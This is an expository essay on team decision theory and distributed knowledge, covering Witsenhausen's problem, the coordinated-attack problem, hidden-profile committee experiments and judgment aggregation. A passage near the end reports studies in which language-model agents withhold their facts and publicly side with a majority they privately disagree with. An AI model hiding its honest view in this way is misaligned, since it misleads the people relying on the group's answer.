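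A non-classical structure removes this guarantee, but linear rules may still be best. Grover and colleagues recount one such case, a version of Witsenhausen's problem whose cost contains no product of the two decision variables. The original cost (x₁ − u₂)² contains the product x₁u₂. If the second controller has to guess the original state instead, its cost is (x₀ − u₂)² and the product disappears. The first controller then does best to signal linearly, stretching the state by about 37 per cent so that the noise matters less, and the total cost is about 0.66. Moving the state to 5 or −5 would give a total cost of about 9.5, because it would destroy the detail that the second controller needs. In the original problem, the first controller can simplify the state that the second has to guess.

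A perfect link between the controllers would make the information nested and reduce the original cost to 0. With a noisy link, linear rules can still be far from optimal. Mehmetoglu and colleagues studied a version with a separate noisy channel between the controllers. When the channel's signal has 2.6 times the power of its noise, the best linear rules cost 0.696, while the best rules they found cost 0.079. The first controller still moves the state to a series of steps. As the channel improves, the steps become smaller and more numerous, because the second controller relies less on the state itself for information.

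Witsenhausen expected non-classical structures to matter most in large or mobile systems, such as air traffic and space missions, where stations are far apart and their links are slow or noisy. They also arise when a single controller has limited memory, because it then chooses later actions without some of the information it used for earlier ones.

Grover and colleagues report that linear rules are optimal and easy to find if the designer replaces the expected cost with a worst-case measure that assumes nothing about the state or the noise. This led the control theorist John Doyle to ask whether the original version of the example matters at all. Grover and colleagues answer that engineers usually have some idea of how large the noise is, and that a design which ignores that knowledge may have a needlessly high cost. They add that knowing only an upper limit on the noise is enough for step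 rules to beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

### How hard it is to find the best rules

Team problems can be hard even without signalling. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that finding the best joint policy is NP-hard for static teams with two members and finitely many observations and actions.

A map-colouring task shows how this can happen. Two people in separate rooms each receive the name of a country on the same map and must answer red, green or blue. They fail if they receive the same country and give different colours, or if they receive neighbouring countries and give the same colour. Anyone who saw both names could easily answer correctly, but the two people can be sure of success only if they follow a valid three-colouring of the whole map, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The designer can't choose the answer for France in isolation, because it has to suit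 every country the other person might have received.

Problems that unfold over time are harder. In a partially observed Markov decision process, a single agent acts repeatedly on a system that it sees only through noisy observations. It can summarise its past in one belief state, as in the first section. In the decentralised version, several agents with a common goal each receive their own observations. Suppose there are two possible observations and two actions, and each agent acts five times, first with no observation and then after each new one. An agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories, and its policy picks an action for each, so it has 2³¹, or about 2 billion, possible policies. Two agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

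Daniel Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compared the two versions over a limited number of steps. The single-agent problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved it. With two or more agents the problem is NEXP-complete, and it is proven that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

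These results concern the worst case, so they do not show that a given team is hard to design, and they are not evidence of difficulty for a team whose information is nested or whose payoff is quadratic and static. A modeller should therefore look for such structure before starting a general search, and should not expect a continuous problem to become easy when it is replaced with a finite one. Christos Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete. Grover and colleagues point out, as other accounts often do not, that the proof needs freedom to choose distributions other than the normal one, so it doesn't show that the original problem is hard in this sense.

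### Is a team really one agent?

Each of these problems is to find a joint policy, which a single designer could choose. One might therefore object that a distributed agent is just a monolithic agent whose only decision is which joint policy to adopt.

Lu and Li use Wu and Verdú's reformulation of Witsenhausen's problem, in which a single designer chooses the probability distribution of x₁. The total cost is k² times the smallest expected squared move that turns the distribution of x₀ into the chosen one, plus the error that remains when the second controller makes the best possible guess. Witsenhausen's rule corresponds to choosing a distribution with half its probability at 5 and half at −5.

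Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis (2013) developed a general method of this kind in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. The first section described its static form, in which an imaginary coordinator gives each member a rule. Over several periods it works as follows:

1. In each period, divide each member's information into the part that all members have, called the common information, and a private remainder. Common information must never be lost.
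2. The coordinator sees only the common information. It gives each member a decision rule for that period.
3. Each member applies the rule to their private information and acts.
4. Some new information may become common. The coordinator uses it, along with the rules it issued, to update a probability distribution over the state of the world and the members' private information.
5. The coordinator chooses each period's rules to maximise the payoff in that period plus the expected value of continuing from the new distribution. It can work these choices out backwards from the last period.

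The method needs no actual coordinator. Each member knows the common information and the method, so each can calculate the same distribution and rules.

Suppose the two clerks who order printer paper, each seeing only one of the two cupboards, now face the same task on two successive days. The cupboards stay unchanged, and the clerks score 1 for each day on which they send the right number of orders. Each evening, both see a book that shows who ordered.

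On the first day, the coordinator might tell each clerk to order only if their own cupboard is empty. This scores 0.75. The book then reveals the contents of both cupboards, so on the second day the coordinator can have the ground-floor clerk place any order that is needed, which scores 1 and brings the total to 1.75. Alternatively, the coordinator might tell the ground-floor clerk always to order and the upstairs clerk never to. This also scores 0.75 on the first day, because it fails only when both cupboards are full. But now the book reveals nothing about the cupboards, so the clerks can expect only 0.75 again on the second day, for a total of 1.5. The first plan does better only because the clerks' actions on the first day reveal what is in their cupboards.

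The same entry in the book can therefore lead to different beliefs. If the upstairs clerk was told to order only if the cupboard was empty, no order from upstairs means that the cupboard is full. If the clerk was told never to order, the probability that the cupboard is full is still 1/2, so the coordinator has to remember its own rules as well as what it has seen.

So the problem again has a central state, which Bayes' rule updates. But that state is a distribution over everything that members may privately know, and the coordinator's choices are rules, whose number can grow very large over several periods. If each clerk received a new yes-or-no observation every day for ten days and never shared any, each would have 1,024 possible private histories, and the number of rules for one clerk on the last day would have 309 digits. The method works best when members soon share what they know.

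Witsenhausen's controllers share no observations, so the coordinator learns nothing between the two decisions, and its central state after the first is the distribution of x₁. Zhu and Başar show that if the rules are linear, the variance adequately summarizes that distribution. For other rules, such as one that puts half the probability at 5 and half at −5, the whole shape of the distribution matters. The redescription replaces two rules with one distribution, but there are infinitely many distributions to compare, and the problem is still unsolved.

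The redescription preserves the expected payoff of every joint policy, so the coordinator's best plan is also the team optimum, which makes the redescription useful for calculation. But it hides how information is spread among the members. The coordinator never sees either cupboard directly. An observer told only that a single Bayesian agent was running the office, and that somebody had looked in both cupboards, would expect it to score 2 over the two days, when the best possible total is 1.75. To explain the difference, or to work out how much a telephone between the floors would add to the score, the observer has to consider what each clerk knows. The description also stops working if one clerk misses an evening's entry in the book, because the entry is then no longer common information and that clerk can't calculate the coordinator's next rules.

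The objection also assumes that somebody chose the joint policy as a whole. If team members adjust their rules one at a time, they may stop at a pair of rules that a coordinator free to choose both would reject. The best linear pair in Witsenhausen's problem is an example.

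## Two commanders with an unreliable messenger

If a clerk misses an evening's entry in the book, this upsets the coordinator's method. The clerk can read the entry the next morning, but that doesn't fully repair the damage if the other clerk doesn't know it has happened. A good decision can therefore depend on what the person making it knows about what someone else knows. The standard example is the coordinated-attack problem, in which two army commanders have to attack together but can communicate only through a messenger who may never arrive.

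### What a group can know

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several ways for a group to know a fact. Three of them matter here:

- The group has distributed knowledge of a fact if somebody who knew everything that each member knows would know it.
- Everyone knows the fact if each member knows it individually.
- The fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

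If both paper cupboards are empty and each clerk has seen only one, the clerks have distributed knowledge that both are empty, although neither knows it. They would both know it if they pooled their information. Halpern and Moses point out that the three conditions coincide when several processors share one memory and know exactly what it contains. A monolithic agent is in that position, so these distinctions never arise for it.

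A puzzle about muddy children shows why the extra levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice can't rule out that her own forehead is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud at all, so she doesn't know that Bob knows at least one of them is muddy. Their father now announces that at least one of them is muddy, and repeatedly asks each child whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then realises that Bob would have said yes if her forehead were clean, and Bob reasons in the same way, so the second time both say yes. Their father told them nothing new about the mud. Telling each of them privately would not have helped, because neither would have learned that the other had heard it.

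### Why no number of messages is enough

One more level of knowledge is enough for Alice and Bob, but no finite number of levels is enough in the coordinated-attack problem, which Halpern and Moses trace to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two commanders, North and South, camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and whoever attacks alone loses. They have no plan to attack unless a message gets through, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

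Suppose North sends South a message proposing an attack at dawn. North does not know whether it arrived, so South acknowledges it. South then does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so North has to confirm it. However many messages they exchange, they can never both be sure.

The following argument applies to every possible plan. Suppose some plan sometimes leads to a joint attack and never to one commander attacking alone. Of all the ways the plan can lead to a joint attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages.

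1. Whoever sent the last message to arrive, say North, attacks without knowing that it arrived.
2. North would therefore also attack if the enemy had captured that messenger and nothing more had got through, because North would have seen exactly the same things.
3. Since the plan never leads to a lone attack, South would attack in that case too.
4. That would be a joint attack with fewer delivered messages, which contradicts the choice in the first place.

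The smallest number cannot be zero, because the commanders do not attack if no message arrives. So no such plan exists.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of knowledge. If a plan guarantees that neither commander attacks alone, a commander who attacks knows that both are attacking, knows that the other knows it, and so on, so the attack must be common knowledge. But each delivered message adds only one more level of knowing that the other knows. They prove that when any message may fail to arrive, communication can't make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge anyway.

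Uncertain timing causes the same trouble even if every message arrives. Suppose the messenger takes either no time at all or exactly one minute. One minute after sending the message, North knows that South has it. South can't tell how long the journey took, so South has to wait a minute after receiving the message to be sure that North knows this. North must allow for both the slower journey and South's wait, which add up to two minutes. Each further level of "North knows that South knows" takes another minute, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If the journey always took exactly one minute, the message would become common knowledge after that minute. The same would happen if the commanders shared a clock and North wrote the sending time on the message.

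Because timing is never perfectly certain in practice, Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, people and computers never acquire common knowledge of anything new. Even the father's announcement doesn't create it, because the children may not take it in at the same instant. Yet people and computers coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses's explanation is that only perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and most tasks can tolerate a small delay.

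### The best plan

The impossibility result concerns guarantees, so it doesn't settle what the commanders should do. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, explains that probabilities are left out of the problem on purpose. The problem treats the commanders as a team playing against nature, and in the computer networks it represents, engineers often can't estimate how likely a message is to get lost because, for example, congestion is very hard to predict.

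If the probabilities are known, the commanders can compare plans by their expected payoffs. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, do this for a version in which only one commander knows whether the enemy is ready. In an illustrative example, the enemy is weak with probability 0.5, and only North can see whether it is. Against a weak enemy, the payoff is 1 for a joint attack and −2 for a lone one. Any attack on a strong enemy has a payoff of −2, and if neither commander attacks, the payoff is 0. Each message arrives with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and North sends one only if the enemy is weak.

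| Plan | Probability of a joint attack | Probability of a lone attack | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| North attacks if the enemy is weak, South on receiving the message | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| North also waits for an acknowledgement | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.315 |
| South also waits for a further confirmation | 0.3645 | 0.0405 | 0.2835 |
| Pooled benchmark | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Waiting for an acknowledgement reduces the chances of a lone attack and a joint attack in the same proportion. Under each of the first three plans, one attack in ten is made alone, because one commander always has to act without knowing whether the last message arrived. Each extra condition therefore multiplies the expected payoff by 0.9. When the commanders exchange acknowledgements in this way, no plan does better than attacking on the first message.

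An extra messenger is more useful for carrying a copy of the original message. With two copies, at least one arrives with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff rises to 0.485. A third copy raises it to 0.4985. By sending more copies, the commanders can get as close as they like to the pooled benchmark, although the impossibility result still rules out certainty.

Morris and Shin suggest why computer scientists may still want stronger guarantees. A designer often needs a limit on how badly a system can perform, or can't work out which plan has the highest expected payoff. But if only the average result matters and the members follow their rules, reliable messages are enough.

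### When each commander counts only their own losses

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who have to coordinate, although only one of them learns which of two games they are in. Their computers then send each other automatic confirmations until one fails to arrive. Even when messages are very reliable, and however many confirmations get through, the players behave quite differently from players with common knowledge of the game.

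Morris and Shin apply this reasoning to the commanders by changing the payoffs. A commander who stays back now gets 0, whatever the other does. A commander who attacks still gets 1 if the other joins in against a weak enemy, and −2 otherwise. The commanders exchange acknowledgements and confirmations until a message gets lost, and then each decides whether to attack.

1. If South has received nothing, the enemy is strong with probability 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. South stays back.
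2. If North sees a weak enemy but has received no acknowledgement, either the message got lost (probability 0.1) or the acknowledgement did (0.09). South has therefore received nothing with probability 0.1/0.19, or 0.53, and will stay back in that case. Attacking is worth at most 0.47 − 2 × 0.53 = −0.58 to North, and staying back is worth 0, so North stays back.
3. If South has the message but no confirmation, it is again 53 per cent likely that North has received no acknowledgement and will stay back. South stays back too.
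4. The same calculation applies after any number of messages, so neither commander ever attacks.

The second step fails if the commanders share the original payoff. Suppose South's rule is to attack on receiving the message. If North attacks without an acknowledgement, the expected payoff is still −0.58. If North stays back, South will attack alone with probability 0.47. North now shares that loss, so the expected payoff is −0.95 and North should attack. The unravelling requires that a commander who stays back loses nothing when the other attacks alone, which is not true when the payoff is shared.

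In general, a commander who knows the enemy is weak should attack if the probability that the other commander will attack is above 2/3 with separate payoffs, or above 0.4 with a common payoff. North's probability of 0.47 lies between these thresholds.

Morris and Shin point out that the unravelling also requires that the commanders can't commit to a plan in advance. They show that the acknowledgements cause the problem. If North sends a single message and South never replies, North is 90 per cent sure that it arrived and is willing to attack even with separate payoffs. Adding acknowledgements lowers North's expected payoff from 0.35 to 0 and South's from 0.45 to 0, whereas extra information can't lower a team's expected payoff.

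The two exchanges differ in how strong a shared belief they produce, not in how many levels of knowledge. Morris and Shin measure this with common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief when everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. If North's single message arrives, it is common 0.9-belief that the enemy is weak. With the long exchange, this never becomes even common 0.5-belief, however many messages get through.

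Another of Morris and Shin's examples is harder still. Two friends choose where to stand on a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. The local friend sees the weather, and the visitor has a forecast that is occasionally wrong. Each wants to be close to the other, and wants the other to be at the bar on dry days and at the restaurant on wet ones. If each follows their own interest, the only stable arrangements ignore the weather, even if the forecast is almost perfect. This is again because their payoffs differ, since neither gains directly from going to the right end. Suppose instead that they maximise the sum of their payoffs and the forecast is wrong one time in ten. They then get 0.7 on average if the local goes by the weather and the visitor by the forecast, compared with 0 for any fixed spot.

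Even with separate payoffs, people do not behave as the unravelling argument predicts. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, cites several experiments on close variants of the problem in which many people chose the equivalent of attacking after finitely many messages. He accepts that some of them may not have thought the situation through, but argues that a commander who has could also reasonably attack after receiving four messages, because any sensible person on the other hill would do so.

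Lederman blames the assumption that the commanders have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Each step of the unravelling relies on one more level of this knowledge: North expects South to be rational, South expects North to expect this, and so on. Lederman constructs models in which both commanders are rational and believe this of each other up to any chosen finite level, yet still attack without common belief that they will. If he is right, Rubinstein's result depends on a convenient modelling assumption and may have little bearing on actual players.

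Lederman also assumes that a rational commander attacks only if he believes that the other will. This rule suits commanders who mainly want to keep their own divisions from being defeated, but it is wrong for a team. When North receives no acknowledgement, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that South will stay back, but he should attack anyway.

### Whether shared values are enough for trust

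A common payoff makes it reasonable to attack, but the commanders also have to know that they share it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo and the computer scientist Wei Dai, who is known for his work on decision theory, debated this point in an online discussion of Ngo's use of the term "distributed agent".

Ngo uses "distributed" in a different sense, for robust agents made up of autonomous parts. He contrasts them with centralized agents, which are more efficient but depend on a centre that an opponent could deceive or take over. He admits that robustness is hard to define formally, because it includes coping with situations that nobody predicted. Autonomy and unpooled information don't always occur together. Two sales offices that apply rules from headquarters to their own figures have unpooled information but little autonomy, while independent partners who share every file have pooled information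 and plenty of autonomy.

Wei Dai asked where a group of fully autonomous agents with the same values would fit. He thought such agents would coordinate easily, because they would have no reason to lie to each other or to benefit themselves at the others' expense. Ngo replied that sharing values is different from trusting each other. His example was a country whose citizens all hate their dictator but can't act together to remove him.

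Wei Dai answered that these citizens do not have the same values in his sense, because each would rather let others take the risk. They are like the commanders with separate payoffs. He meant something stricter, such as two AI systems with the same utility function over histories of the world and the same prior probabilities. Ngo agreed that the dictatorship was only the closest real example he could find. But he maintained that even agents with identical, selfless values might be unsure that the others shared them. Each would then prefer to control resources itself, and they would have the same conflicts as selfish players.

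Such doubts can stop the commanders from cooperating even when they want the same thing. Suppose that North is loyal, but South thinks there is an even chance that North works for the enemy. A traitor would report a weak enemy every day and never attack, while a loyal North reports one on only half the days. When South receives a report of a weak enemy, South's probability that North is loyal falls from 1/2 to 1/3. South should attack only if this probability is above 0.4, so South ignores the report. A loyal North who expects this also stays back, and the commanders get 0 instead of 0.35.

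North's doubt about whether South trusts it can have the same effect, even if South trusts North completely. North's message arrives with probability 0.9, and North should attack only if South is more than 40 per cent likely to attack. North therefore has to be at least 44 per cent sure that South trusts it.

Wei Dai and Ngo are describing different situations. If the agents know that they share values, and each knows that the others know it, Wei Dai is right that they have no motive to deceive. Ngo's objection applies when the agents share values but can't be sure that they do. Team theory includes Wei Dai's situation in its definition of a team and does not explain how the members came to know that they have a common goal.

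The commanders can know that they share a goal without knowing which plan to follow. As in Hi-Lo, they can be stuck at a poor person-by-person optimum, because if neither expects the other to attack, both are right to stay back. The dictatorship Ngo describes could last for the same reason even if its citizens were entirely selfless, as long as each expected the others to stay at home.

Ngo thinks agents can escape such traps without a leader if each values honesty for its own sake, since they can then tell each other what they want and be believed. He gives the example of honesty boxes in small towns, where sellers leave goods unattended and trust buyers to pay. Wei Dai thinks self-interest is enough to explain the boxes, because a thief risks a great loss of reputation for a very small gain.

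## A committee whose members hold different facts

Unlike the two commanders, who had to rely on a messenger who might never arrive, the members of a committee sit at one table, hear whatever anybody says and usually want the same outcome. If a committee could therefore be modelled as a single agent that knows everything its members know, they would reach the pooled benchmark by talking. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested this with a task called a hidden profile. The members' facts together favour one option, but the facts that each member holds favour another, so the members can find the best option only by combining what they know.

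### An election with three candidates

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as a grade average or a view on dormitory visiting hours, which other students had rated beforehand as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and four negative ones, while B and C had four of each. A was the best candidate only in the sense that it had more attributes students valued.

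In one condition, every member read all the facts. In the other two, each member read ten facts about each candidate, eight that everybody received and two that nobody else in the group had. One of these split conditions was designed to make all four members prefer B. Stasser and Titus gave A's four negative points to everyone but divided the eight positive ones among the members, two each. They did the reverse for B, so each member read all four positive points but only one of the negative ones.

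| Candidate | All the facts | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 positive, 4 negative | 2 positive, 4 negative |
| B | 4 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative |
| C | 4 positive, 4 negative | 1 positive, 1 negative |

The other split condition treated A in the same way, but two members read facts that favoured B and two read facts that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to bring out more of the facts.

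The students read the descriptions, privately stated a preference, handed the descriptions back and discussed the candidates from memory. The instructions warned them that the others might have information they lacked.

| Condition | Members for A before discussion | Members for A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Facts split, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
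| Facts split, favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

When the facts were split, discussion slightly reduced support for A, although each group had all the facts between its members. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winner had started with the most support or tied for it. Seven groups with split facts chose A, and all seven included at least two members who preferred A from the start. Members of groups with split facts also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, even though most of them had already read those points. Their recall of the winner's bad points, which they could have learned from each other, did not improve significantly.

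Later studies have confirmed the basic result many times. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations, and groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Decisions were better when more of the unshared facts came up, and this mattered more than the share of the discussion spent on them. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) conducted a broader meta-analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups. In every type of case they compared, teams that shared more information performed better.

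Discussion can still help. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), human groups worked on three new tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4 per cent.

### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus's explanation works even if nobody hides anything. Suppose each of the four members mentions any fact they know with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A fact that all four know goes unmentioned with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so it comes up with probability 0.87, compared with 0.40 for a fact that only one member knows.

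This is enough to make the group choose wrongly in the version that favours B. If a candidate's score is the number of positive points minus the number of negative ones, each member starts with −2 for A and 3 for B. The other three members hold six more positive points about A and three more negative points about B, and a member hears on average 2.4 of the former and 1.2 of the latter. The average scores after the discussion are 0.4 for A and 1.8 for B, so B still wins, although with all the facts A would score 4 and B 0. A overtakes B on average only if members mention more than five-ninths of what they know.

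Stasser and Titus also expected a second bias, that people tend to recall and mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. If B's supporters mention facts against B or for A only half as often, with probability 0.2, the average scores after the discussion are −0.8 for A and 2.4 for B. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, also list information overload among the causes of failure, since members may have more facts than they can remember.

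Adding members does not solve the problem. In a group of seven, a fact that everyone knows comes up with probability 0.97, but a fact that only one member knows still comes up with probability 0.40. *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles* studied online discussions among 4 to 32 people and found that medium-sized groups did best. Tausczik and Huang suggest that larger groups share more facts but find it harder to clear up misunderstandings.

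If sampling were the whole problem, getting every fact mentioned would be enough. An experiment in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) gives this idea some support. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They talked more about the facts they all had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

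### When all the facts come out

The rival explanation is that people judge new facts in light of their first preference. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested this in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Participants read some of the facts about a hiring decision. Then, instead of holding a discussion, each read alone the record of an invented one in which every fact came up. Those whose first facts pointed to the wrong candidate hardly ever switched to the right one. They also rated facts that supported their first choice as better evidence than those that contradicted it.

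But the invented speakers confirmed one another's shared facts, which could have made those facts more convincing. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, therefore tested the effect of this confirmation against that of participants' own first preferences. Candidate A was again the best, and the facts that the speakers confirmed favoured B, but some participants had first read facts that favoured C. Of these participants, 58 per cent still chose C, 23 per cent chose A and 19 per cent chose B, so their own first preference mattered more than the confirmation.

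The second experiment replaced the record of a discussion with three plain lists of facts. Each list on its own favoured the wrong candidate, but together they favoured the right one.

| What participants did | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| Alone: read one list, stated a preference, read the other two, decided | 25% of 16 people |
| Alone: read all three lists, decided | 78% of 18 people |
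| Alone: read one complete list without repeats, decided | 87% of 15 people |
| In threes: read one list each, stated a preference, discussed, decided | 7% of 15 groups |

People in the first two rows read the same lists before deciding and did not rely on anyone else to mention a fact, so sampling cannot explain the gap between 25 and 78 per cent. The first group had formed an early preference from one list. The experiment also labelled that list as the participant's own information, which may have increased its influence.

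Faulmüller and colleagues then asked how much of the groups' failure this effect could explain. Suppose that three people hear all the facts and each has a 0.25 probability of choosing the right candidate. A majority of them will be right 16 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from the 7 per cent of real groups that chose correctly. If instead a single member who is right always convinces the other two, the group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent, so it still fails 42 per cent of the time after a complete exchange of facts. The samples are too small to show precisely how much each of the two explanations contributes. Faulmüller and colleagues accept that both do, because a group can't use a fact that nobody mentions.

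Repetition may also lead to somewhat worse decisions. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) reports three experiments in which people gave extra weight to facts they had encountered several times, even after a warning to ignore the repetition. In the experiment with the lists, repetition seems to have mattered less than an early preference. The shared facts appeared on all three lists, but people who read the lists together did not do significantly worse than those who read each fact once.

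A later and much narrower meta-analysis, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, combines nine of its authors' own studies to examine whether a first preference influences men and women differently.

Disagreement at the start can reduce the influence of members' first preferences, although it did not help Stasser and Titus's groups. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that disagreed at first did better, even if no member had initially preferred the right candidate. A chair who wants the committee to use all its facts therefore has reason to collect them before anyone states a preference, and to keep the discussion going if everybody agrees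 at once.

Groups of language models also fail at hidden profiles, but in tests by Li and colleagues they failed mainly because agents did not share all their facts. The benchmark has 65 tasks, most of them for four agents, and the agents do not know that their information differs. Across 15 models, groups reached 30.1 per cent accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested groups in which every agent had to state all its facts in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so these models, unlike Faulmüller's participants, could use the facts once they had them. Under a lighter rule, each agent shares one or two facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong, and GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent. *Multi-agent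 discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models and compares what agents said in the group with what they answered in private. Discussion helped less when agents more often sided in public with a majority they disagreed with, and it helped more when they were instructed to answer honestly. In the paper's mathematical model, a small correct minority can grow only if agents hide their disagreement less than a fraction γ/(γ + a) of the time, where γ is the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer and a is the chance that an agent which goes along with the majority also adopts its view. With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is about 55 per cent. Discussion also helped more when the models' step-by-step reasoning was turned off, because agents with reasoning on were more likely to adopt the majority's answer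 in private as well.

### Why conclusions are a poor substitute for facts

Committees often save time by asking what each member thinks. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis (1982) studied two people with the same prior who repeatedly tell each other how likely they think an event is and revise their estimates. If each has only finitely many possible pieces of information, their estimates become equal after a finite number of rounds. But the estimate they agree on can differ from the one they would reach by sharing their facts.

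For example, suppose Carol sees one bit and Dan sees another. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Carol and Dan want to know whether the bits match.

1. Carol sees a 1. Dan's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so she says that the probability of a match is one half.
2. She would have said the same if she had seen a 0, so Dan learns nothing about her bit from her estimate.
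3. Dan's estimate is also one half, whichever bit he sees, so Carol learns nothing from him either.

Carol and Dan agree, and can repeat their estimates until the agreement is common knowledge, but this brings them no closer to knowing whether their bits match. If they score 1 for guessing correctly, their expected payoff is 0.5. The pooled benchmark is 1, and they can reach it if Carol says "My bit is 1" and Dan replies with the answer.

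The example depends on each bit being equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, Carol's estimate is 0.6 when she sees a 1 and 0.4 when she sees a 0, so Dan can infer her bit and work out the answer. But if the probability is 0.51, her estimate is either 0.51 or 0.49, and she will probably say "about half" in both cases. Committee members reveal even less if they only name a favourite.

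The stores in the retail chain could coordinate through their orders because each order gave the warehouse the one number it needed about that store. But in the student election, when all four members name B, their votes reveal none of A's good points. A member may also treat the three other votes for B as independent reasons to choose B, when they rest largely on the same shared facts.

In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups try to identify the right suspect from a set of clues. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when each member had some clues of their own, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best. Strangers tended to combine their judgements, while people who knew each other pooled their information.

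### Majority votes that contradict each other

Committee members who share a prior and all their facts will reach the same probabilities. Real members may still disagree after a full discussion because they weigh the evidence differently, and they then need a way to combine their opinions into one. Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that majority voting can leave the group with inconsistent beliefs.

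Suppose Carol, Dan and Eve are hiring a lecturer. They agree to appoint the candidate if and only if the candidate teaches well and does good research.

| | Teaches well? | Good research? | Appoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dan | Yes | No | No |
| Eve | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority also rejects the appointment that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A single agent with these three beliefs would have made a mistake in logic.

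Other voting rules do not get round the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that when the questions are connected in this way, no procedure can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- it works for any consistent opinions the members may have;
- it gives all members equal weight;
- it settles each question only by what the members think about that question, and treats all questions alike;
- it always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

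In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit reply that a group can still be an agent if it drops one of these conditions, and they think the third is the best one to drop. The committee could vote only on teaching and research and let the decision follow from the results. Its judgements would then be consistent, but it would appoint the candidate even though two of its three members think it should not.

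The committee also has to decide which questions to vote on first. If it votes on teaching and then on the appointment, it approves the teaching but rejects the appointment, so it has to conclude that the research is poor, although two of the three members think it is good. A committee can avoid a fixed order by taking provisional votes on everything and then discussing which result to change. This is more flexible, but somebody has to check every new judgement against the earlier ones. Voting only on the appointment is simpler and respects the majority's view of the outcome, but leaves the committee with no agreed reasons to give the candidate or to apply in the next case.

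The voting procedure also affects which mistakes the committee makes. Suppose candidates have each quality with probability 0.5 and each member judges each quality correctly with probability 0.7, all independently. If the committee votes on the two qualities separately, it appoints 61 per cent of the candidates who have both, compared with 49 per cent if it votes directly on the appointment. But it also appoints 17 per cent of those who have only one, compared with 11 per cent. Both procedures reach the right decision about 81 per cent of the time, so the better one depends on whether it is worse to miss a good lecturer or to hire an unsuitable one.

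Members may also have a reason to misreport their views. Dan thinks the candidate teaches well but opposes the appointment. If he says the teaching is poor, the vote on teaching goes the other way and the committee rejects the candidate.

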